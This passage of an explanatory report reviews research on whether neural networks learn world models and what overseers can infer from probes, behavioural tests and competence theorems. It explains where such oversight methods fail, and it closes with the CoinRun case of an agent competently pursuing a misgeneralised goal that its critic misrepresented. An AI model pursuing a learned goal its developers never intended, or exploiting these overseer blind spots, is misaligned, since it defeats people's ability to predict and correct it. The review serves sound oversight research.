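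### Seven language models and a weaker kind of evidence

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. That is still low, but the increase suggests that the models were less reliable at working out how the game would continue than at judging the current position.

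Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' activity instead of editing it. They looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activity into another's, and measured how similar the results were. Scores for different pairs ranged from about 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes, because different models had learned much the same representation.

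This conclusion is doubtful because the compared models were trained on only 20,000 games and still chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time on the random games, so they did not share a reliable representation of the board. Models that had learned the same shortcuts from the same games could also look alike. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on several versions of Othello's rules. Vectors from one version's probes could edit the model's internal board in another version about as well as that version's own vectors, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether two representations have the same function.

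### What a good probe score can hide

A probe can succeed without finding anything that the network worked out. For example, the warehouse robot that runs on a lookup table has no representation of the corridor, but it registers the red light that always accompanies a lowered barrier. While the bulb works, a probe trained to detect a closed corridor will be right every time, because it can pick up the light directly from the robot's input.

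Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well simple inputs alone predict the fact in question, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. What matters is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the warehouse, the light alone predicts the barrier perfectly, so the floor and the ceiling are both 1. No probe score could therefore show that the robot had inferred anything.

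Garg tried this on transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. When Garg changed the data so that random noise mattered more, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the new data contained less information about this variation, but an overseer who tracked only the raw score would have thought the network's representation had broken down.

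Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models, on geography, Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up when compared with what the input text alone predicts, but the text largely explained others.

A probe can also find information that the network computes but never uses. For example, a robot's camera network might register the barrier while its route depends only on the light. If the bulb failed, a probe would correctly read "barrier down" as the robot drove into the barrier. To discover the problem, the overseer would have to edit the internal record of the barrier and see that the route stayed the same.

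### Two routes to the same corner

Overseers can also test for a state without looking inside the network. The test is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s. If two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations must be possible after both. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be possible after only one of them. A taxi that reaches a corner by going north and then east can take the same routes from there as one that went east and then north.

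The separating continuation may be long, so checking single moves can mislead. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

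Vafa and colleagues built two measures from the theorem. To measure compression, they take two histories that lead to the same state, generate up to 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history, and check that it accepts them all after the other. A single mismatch counts as a failure. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. To measure distinction, they take two different states and check whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are valid from one state but not the other.

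They applied these measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activity. The researchers also tested how the networks handled detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn and let it continue to the destination.

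| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of separating continuations found) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance of 1% per turn | Detour chance of 10% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

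Melanie Mitchell's example of blocked streets comes from this study, although the researchers forced changes of direction and left the streets open. In the first row, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn lowered the share of valid routes by 30 percentage points. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so about 32% of routes would include at least one detour at that rate. A single detour apparently made the network fail almost every time.

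Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the random-walk network's directions implied. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct directions, at the rate the network made errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. So random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

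Yet this network handled detours almost perfectly until they affected more than half of all turns. An overseer would have expected worse from its compression score of 0.50. That score depends partly on the threshold for accepting a turn. The network scores 0.16 at a threshold of 10% and 0.99 at one in a million, but at the lower threshold it finds only 11% of the continuations that separate different states. No threshold gave it a perfect result on both measures, but an overseer shouldn't rely too heavily on a single score.

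The same paper tested the two versions of OthelloGPT that Li and colleagues had trained. The table combines results from both studies.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares wrong, best nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction (share of separating continuations found) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
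| Fully legal games, 10% chance of a detour per move | 97% | 5% |

The championship version does only somewhat worse than the other on the first two tests, but by the last three it hardly tracks the board at all. Expert players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a network that learns only from their games can't tell the two apart. Likewise, a network that learns only from taxi drivers who never take a pointless turn can't tell pointless turns from impossible ones. This matters for overseers because most of the text and video that AI systems learn from also comes from people who were trying to achieve something.

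### Searching for the move that breaks a network

Random detours are a mild test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, February 2026) describes a way to search for failures directly. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal history. Nobody can check every history, but one counterexample shows that a network is unsound, and finding it doesn't require a threshold for what the network accepts.

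Researchers trained 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, on six sets of games and with four training methods. An adversary then played White against each network, making only legal moves. For each legal move it could make, the strongest adversary checked the probability the network would give to each possible reply, then chose the move after which some illegal reply was most probable.

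None of the 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest sets played legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. One of these, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves the network rated most likely, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 97% against the strongest adversary. The adversary modelled on Vafa and colleagues' detours did no better than random play against most networks, so surviving detours is weaker evidence of a sound model than it appears.

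A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust. The strongest adversary made it fail in only about 39% of games that began with an opening from the training set. But when games began with random legal moves, the failure rate rose to 67% after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Much of the network's apparent soundness came from staying close to positions that people reach. Several other networks failed abruptly once a game ran past 150 moves, the longest in their training data, although the number of moves played should make little difference to a network that relies on the board.

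Balogh and Jelasity also used their chess networks to test whether the board found by probes affected the networks' moves. One adversary, which chose the moves that most confused the probe, was often less successful than random play at provoking illegal moves. When it did provoke one from a network trained on one of the three largest sets, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases, so the network usually made an illegal move even though the probe could read a board that ruled it out. Training the network to predict the board as a second task barely improved its soundness.

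This result is not quite comparable to the Othello result, though it looks like the opposite. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move, and they did not edit the network's internal board and observe the effect. Their networks may have used a board in earlier layers. Their results do show that an accurate probe can be a bad guide to the next move, as it was for Okcu and colleagues' model, which walked into a wall it had correctly reported.

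### Teaching the network something new

The third approach relies on the idea that a world model shapes what a system learns next. Suppose an overseer wants the warehouse robots to sound a horn whenever the short corridor is closed, and trains them on a few trips with a red light. If a robot represents the corridor as closed, it should also sound the horn when the bulb is dead and the barrier is visible. The robot with the table will link the horn to the light instead.

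Vafa, Chang and colleagues call their version an inductive bias probe (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another.

1. Choose a world model to test for, and use it to work out the state after each input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and pick 100 examples. Any two inputs with the same state have the same label.
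3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record the labels it predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 different random labellings.

A network respects state if it tends to give two inputs the same label whenever they lead to the same state. It distinguishes state if it doesn't habitually give the same label to inputs that lead to different states. In symbols, where m(x) is the predicted label for input x and φ(x) is its state,

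respects state = P(m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishes state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, because one that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish between different states.

They also applied the method to planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted where the planets would go with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

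The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and obtained five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. When they gave the true state to a very simple predictor, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times. An overseer could have trusted the network's forecasts of orbits without knowing what it would predict about anything else.

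*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it could not measure distance well enough to compute gravity. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data to stop errors building up.

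The network then learned a different kind of model depending on how much of the past it could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. Both kinds of network predict undisturbed orbits well, but if a passing object knocked a planet off course, a network that continues ellipses should go wrong, because the earlier positions would belong to a different ellipse. So developers may have some control over which kind of model a network learns, at least when they already know the right answer and can choose the design to suit it.

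Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on 20 million Othello games, and its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. The test for the board gave these scores.

| Othello transformer | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on games first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on games | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning to play had not made the network more likely to treat equal boards alike, but had made it more likely to treat different boards as the same. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained network's score for distinguishing pairs of different boards was 0.458 when both boards allowed the same next moves and 0.625 when they allowed different ones. The network tended to group boards by the possible next moves, which were all it needed for its original task, much as MuZero's model needs only rewards, values and good moves.

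### How the Othello results fit together

These results are compatible because the researchers tested for different things. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues showed that one network represents the board internally and uses it to predict legal moves. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a similar network relies on the board when it has to learn an unrelated task from 100 examples. A network could use the board to predict moves without relying on it to learn other tasks.

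The 2025 scores are also weaker evidence against a world model than they seem. The test used only the first ten moves of games, all rearrangements of a single opening, and the results varied with the number of training examples. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing state rose from 0.624 to 0.853, while its score for respecting state fell from 0.703 to 0.578. More importantly, training on games did help with more natural new tasks. When the task was to tell which colour had more pieces, the transformer trained on games was 95.6% accurate, against 75.4% for the one without that training. A network with no useful knowledge of the board would be unlikely to gain so much.

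Differences in training games explain another part of the disagreement. The version of OthelloGPT trained on random games passed the compression and distinction tests, while the version trained on championship games failed them. People who cite "OthelloGPT" for or against world models may therefore be talking about different networks.

Finally, one network can contain more than one kind of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that mechanisms that track the state of the world coexist with shallow rules of thumb, and that researchers should ask which of them handles a given task. OthelloGPT's endgames fit this description, as do the heuristics Lin and colleagues found in it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that the network has an accurate but imperfect model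 of the board, which seems fair for the version trained on random games. But an overseer who knows only that a network has a good model and some shortcuts can't predict what it will do in a new situation, because she doesn't know which will determine its output.

### From small networks to frontier models

Nearly all these networks are small and were trained on only one kind of data. OthelloGPT has 25 million parameters, and the largest of the taxi networks has 1.5 billion. A frontier model is trained on a wide range of text, code and images, which might force it to learn more general world models or might give it more shortcuts.

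Tests on larger models are less direct. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was only 0.21 because it often accepted different continuations after clues that meant the same thing. In 2025, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the other 440. Most predictions were poor. All these models are now well behind the frontier.

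In 2026, Djaffal and colleagues tested two more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But they examined world models that the systems wrote out on request, and compared them with the reference for at most three steps from the start. A model that writes a faulty description of a game may still track the game correctly while playing it, and one that writes a correct description may track the game incorrectly.

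Editing a large model's internal activity can change what it writes. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When the researchers amplified it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the model has a concept that affects its writing, but it isn't evidence that the model tracks a changing situation, as OthelloGPT does with its board.

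The tests also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can query a model can compare its answers after two equivalent histories, as Vafa and colleagues did with the seating puzzles. Probes and edits require access to the model's internal activity, and the full inductive bias test requires fine-tuning the model a hundred times, so outside overseers usually can't run these tests without the developer's help.

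A harder problem is that all of these methods need someone to specify the true state. The rules define it in chess and Othello, and an engineer could make a reasonable list for the warehouse. But for an assistant that handles a company's email, it is unclear which facts should determine the next action, and therefore when two histories have led to the same state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can test a network for any world model they think of, but they have no general way to discover the one it uses.

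## What theory says about world models and distribution shift

Probes, edits and fine-tuning look for a world model inside a particular network, while a small group of theorems shows what a system must have learned if it performs well across a wide enough range of situations. Where the theorems apply, an overseer can infer something about a system's world model from its performance record, without access to its internals.

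The "good regulator theorem", published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. A controller that always does the same thing fits that description. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof.

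### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result. They describe the environment as a causal network, a factored model whose links also stand for cause and effect. It lists the variables, the direct causes of each one and its probabilities given those causes. An intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, for example by holding the light at red. A mixture of interventions picks one at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has happened but can't practise in the changed environment. Its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy.

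Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of interventions, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal network for all the variables that affect its success. If the agent has a small regret, its choices determine an approximate network. The errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal network has enough information to choose well under any of these mixtures.

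The proof mixes two interventions and finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely the barrier is to come down if she cuts the warehouse's power. She covers the robot's sensors and tells it that she will cut the power with probability q and otherwise lower the barrier by hand. If r is the chance that a power cut brings the barrier down, the corridor is closed with probability

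qr + (1 − q).

The robot should switch routes when r = 1 − 1/(2q). If it takes the short corridor whenever q is above 0.625 and the long one whenever q is below, r must be 0.2. The engineer has worked out the effect of a power cut from the robot's route choices and the number of steps each route takes.

She can repeat the test with the power kept on. If r changes, the power affects the barrier. She can fill in the rest of the network by working backwards from the length of the trip to its causes, and then to their causes. Richens and Everitt tried the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

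The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its success. Choosing a route qualifies, but rearranging the shelves would not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- Whoever reconstructs the network knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
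- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe.

The last assumption is by far the most demanding. Exceptions also occur in finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects how much the results vary but not their average.

The theorem sometimes lets an overseer anticipate failure. If the training data can't show which of two variables causes the other, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with every intervention on both, unless the method adds correct assumptions of its own. This is because such an agent would contain information that the data lacked. Logs in which the light and the barrier always agree have this problem. An overseer who reads them can tell, without knowing how the robot works, that it may fail after some change to the light or the barrier.

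### Reaching many different goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They wanted to know whether one can build a general agent without a world model, as Rodney Brooks had proposed. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change.

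A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or taking a certain action now. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent has a failure rate of at most d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

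Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

| True probability P | Failure rate d | Largest error at n = 51 | Largest error at n = 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
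| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The second row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. With goals of 501 steps, its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.1. The third row is less reassuring for overseers, because an agent could treat a rare hazard as impossible and still meet the standard. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the possible error at depth 51 is twice the probability.

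### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper picks up a box on 70% of attempts. The robot will make 20 attempts and can choose between two goals: turn left first and then succeed at most k times, or turn right first and then succeed more than k times. It can't influence how often the gripper works, so it can only choose which outcome to predict, and its first turn shows its choice.

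The robot should turn right when k is 13, because the chance of more than 13 successes is 61%, and left when k is 14, because the chance of at most 14 successes is 58%. Since it switches at 14 out of 20, the estimate of P is 0.7. In general, the best agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of attempts times P.

A less competent robot may switch at a slightly different point. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could still turn right at k = 14, because a 42% chance of success is more than 0.7 times the best available chance of 58%. It would then switch at 15, giving an estimate of 0.75. More attempts make the estimate more precise but the goal deeper. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, and the first turn adds one, so 20 attempts require a depth of 41.

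An overseer who repeats this for every state, action and outcome can recover the whole transition model from the agent's answers. Unlike probing, the method doesn't require access to the network's activity. For each probability, the proof requires competence at only about n goals of this kind, although the theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version that compares runs of successes with runs of failures. The gripper has a 34% chance of succeeding three times in a row, a 30% chance of failing a single attempt and a 24% chance of succeeding four times in a row. A robot that always picks the more likely option will choose three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes. Those two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

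The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state could lead to at most 5 next states. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these training amounts.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
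|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still worked well on average for agents with enough experience, which matters because real systems will also fail at some goals.

Increasing goal depth beyond about 100 hardly reduced the error, but more training did. This is probably because the agents planned with explicit models they had learned from their training steps, and the method recovered those models, including their mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model has learned one anyway.

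### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound is uninformative about agents whose goals have a depth of one, meaning that the next action must achieve them immediately. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be optimal at every such goal even though its choices provide no information about any transition probability.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. A robot with two grips will choose the first whether their success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The proof uses the extreme case, in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

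This theorem supports part of the case for training agents one step at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues did. It does not rule out such an agent learning a world model.

The result also holds only while the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that make a single decision, and even these agents need a causal model to cope with every mixture of interventions. To know when to switch routes, the warehouse robot has to know how likely the barrier is to come down, not just which route is usually better. An agent with short-sighted goals therefore still needs a world model if it must handle many kinds of distribution shift.

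### Randomness and hidden states

The assumptions that the agent sees the whole state and that it never acts at random are both unrealistic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes them in turn.

An agent that acts at random can hide some of what it knows. If it tosses a coin to choose between two either-or goals, it will succeed at least half as often as the best agent without knowing anything about the gripper. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The agent must then lean towards the likelier goal whenever the gap between the two is large enough, and an overseer can look for the point where it starts to lean the other way. For m attempts, the error is at most

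√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − d)/(1 − 2d)).

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this is about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.046 at 501. Without randomness, the bounds were 0.105 and 0.033.

The same bound holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks identical to it, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the shelf and try the gripper again without knowing where it is, so it only has to judge at the start which result is more likely.

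The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent can succeed without noticing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities. Rewarding speed, Cifuentes adds, could also make the result false. The extension is therefore weak evidence that a competent robot keeps track of a barrier it can't see.

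*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to that question. It treats predictions as bets on what an action will lead to, and assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average. If enough of the bets have a clear right answer, the agent's memory must distinguish between situations that call for different predictions. This is similar to the Myhill-Nerode test for state, but applied to the agent's memory.

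Cifuentes also made the goals much simpler. The either-or goal about 20 attempts covers every possible order of successes and failures, more than a million in all. He shows that goals with only two alternatives, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row, are enough. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

### New goals and new environments

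A robot that can pursue any goal in its usual warehouse may still fail when the warehouse changes. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

The difference concerns variables that change at the same moment. Suppose the barrier and the light always change together, with the barrier down and the light red on 20% of trips. To plan for any goal in this warehouse, the robot needs to know how likely each combination is, but not whether the barrier controls the light or the reverse, because the probabilities are the same either way.

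Now suppose the light sticks on red and someone tells the robot, which can't see the barrier from where it chooses a corridor. A robot that knows the barrier controls the light will ignore the light, put p at 0.2 and take the short corridor, which averages 5.6 steps. A robot that has the relationship backwards will conclude that the short corridor is always closed and take the long one, which is 8 steps long. The two robots could have been equally good at every goal until the light stuck.

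Richens and Everitt show that an agent that chooses optimally under every intervention for one goal must have the information it would need for other goals that depend on the same variables. Doing well on many goals in one environment doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle changes to that environment. An overseer who tests a system on hundreds of new tasks in one environment therefore learns less about how it would respond to a broken part than the number of tasks suggests, and she also needs tests that change the environment itself.

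### What an overseer can infer from competence

The theorems answer Brooks's challenge only in a limited sense. They show that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain the information in a world model, but not what form that information takes inside the agent. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal, or for every intervention, would satisfy them just as well as a simulator or a set of causal rules. No real system could store such a table for a rich environment, but that follows from limits on memory and training, not from the theorems.

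The theorems also don't show that the agent uses the information to plan. Richens and colleagues say that their result concerns what the policy encodes and doesn't justify deeper claims about what the agent knows. A policy could act without simulating anything, as Dreamer's policies do.

The recovered model is also hard to read. It lists the probabilities of moving between states, and the overseer has to specify the states before she can ask about them. For a warehouse with ten yes-or-no variables, the list would have over a million entries per action. The theorem doesn't provide the causal structure, though she could search the list for it.

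Competence still helps with prediction. Suppose the robot's regret is never more than one step in any situation. The short route averages 4 + 8p steps and the long one takes 8, so the robot must take the short route when p is below 0.375 and the long one when p is above 0.625. Between those values, it could take either. An overseer who knows the true p can therefore predict most of the robot's choices without inspecting its internals.

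This method depends on the overseer's knowledge of the world. If the robot knows more than she does about its surroundings, she can predict that it will succeed but not how. And like MuZero's model, the causal network that Richens and Everitt guarantee can leave out anything that doesn't affect the agent's goal.

### Recovering what the agent believes

An overseer who wants to foresee an agent's mistakes needs to know what the agent takes to be true, including where it is wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant of their result for this purpose. They replace the assumption that the agent succeeds in the real world with the assumption that it has its own world model and makes choices that would be close to optimal if that model were correct. The same either-or goals can then be used to recover the agent's own model, with the same error bound.

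Suppose the gripper has worn out and now works on only 40% of attempts, but the robot still believes it works on 70%. When k is 13, the robot will turn right and try for more than 13 successes in 20, although the true chance of that is under 1%. An overseer who finds that the robot switches at 14 can infer that it believes the success rate is about 70%, compare this with the gripper's record, and foresee the failure.

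The consistency assumption is weaker than those of older theorems of this kind, which require strict rationality and a preference order over every possible action. But consistency is harder to check than competence, because an overseer can measure how often a robot succeeds but can't directly measure how closely its choices follow a model she hasn't yet recovered. If the robot switches at 14 because it plans badly, the overseer will infer a belief that the robot doesn't have. The variant also assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

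### Failures are the hard case

The guarantees apply where the agent does well, but overseers most need to predict its failures. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the Pong tests) shows that this gap is unavoidable for a broad class of agents, those that choose without randomness using only the goal and the current state. Unless such an agent is optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which it fails more often. Small shortfalls compound over a long sequence of sub-goals, much as prediction errors do over a rollout.

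Their alternative is to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at transitions where an agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

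That map would be useful to an overseer, but making it requires the true transition probabilities, from a simulator or good records, and nobody has those for an unfamiliar environment. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, some false world model would always make its behaviour look nearly optimal. An overseer therefore can't tell from the agent's failures whether it believed something false or planned badly.

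Even perfect knowledge of the training environment may not determine what a system does next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work on its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who are also taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all its records, including the patients' blood pressure, but they favor different treatments for the new patients.

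| | Good outcomes in training | With the new drug, first model | With the new drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The paper derives a criterion for when an overseer can rule out a decision in advance. The criterion is easier to meet if the new condition, here the fixed blood pressure, was already common among the training patients. In this example, only two in five had it, which was too few. An overseer could have watched the system correctly choose treatment A for years and still not know which treatment it would give the first patient on the new drug.

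## How goals and planning come between beliefs and actions

The medical AI was hard to predict because overseers couldn't tell from its records what it believed about the new patients. But even an overseer who knew exactly what a system believed could mispredict its next action, because the action also depends on the system's goal and on how it uses its beliefs and goals to reach a decision.

### Two robots with the same beliefs

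Suppose the warehouse buys a second robot with an exact copy of the first one's world model. The long route passes a charger, and the second robot treats a visit to it as worth 3 steps. It therefore counts the long route as 8 − 3 = 5 steps and takes the short corridor only when 4 + 8p is below 5, that is, when p is below 0.125. The first robot takes the short corridor whenever p is below 0.5.

At p = 0.3, the short route averages 6.4 steps. The first robot compares this with 8 and takes the short route, while the second compares it with 5 and takes the long one. Both robots have the same beliefs about the warehouse, so an overseer could read the whole world model without error and still not know which route each robot would take.

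Records of past trips would not help her either. While the bulb works, p is always close to 0 or 1, and both robots take the short corridor when the light is dark and the long one when it is red. When the bulb fails and an engineer tells them so, both put p at 0.2, but only the second robot changes its route. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases like this, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not after conditions change. The paper adds that earlier results on the limits of predicting agents from behaviour take the agent's goal as given. An overseer who doesn't know the goal can therefore predict less than those results imply.

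She can find the goal by experiment if she controls what the robot believes. If she gradually raises p and the robot switches routes at p*, the charger must be worth 4 − 8p* steps to it. A switch at 0.125 means the charger is worth 3 steps. In Richens and Everitt's method, the engineer instead knows the goal and infers a belief from the switch. An overseer who knows neither the goal nor the belief learns only which combinations of the two are possible. For example, a robot that goes the long way may put p at 0.3 and value the charger, or put p at 0.6 and not value it at all.

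A system can also have a good world model and use it badly. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qian and colleagues gave language-model agents a perfect simulator of their environment. The agents often failed to consult it when it would have helped, or misused its output, and forcing them to use it could make them perform worse. Kumar and colleagues had more success in text games when they let agents query a separate model about what was still uncertain, such as which cupboards might hold a missing object. Even an overseer who could read either model perfectly would still have to predict when the agent would consult it and what it would do with the answer.

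### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Developers choose what to reward, but a system may learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training. In goal misgeneralisation, the system keeps its skills after a distribution shift and uses them to pursue that goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

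The researchers' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent got through the levels competently but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain how AI models become misaligned, and distinguishes it from cases where developers specify the wrong goal.

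An overseer might try to read the agent's goal from its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. That suggests the agent was trying to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An overseer who trusted the critic would have expected the agent to stay beside the wall, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

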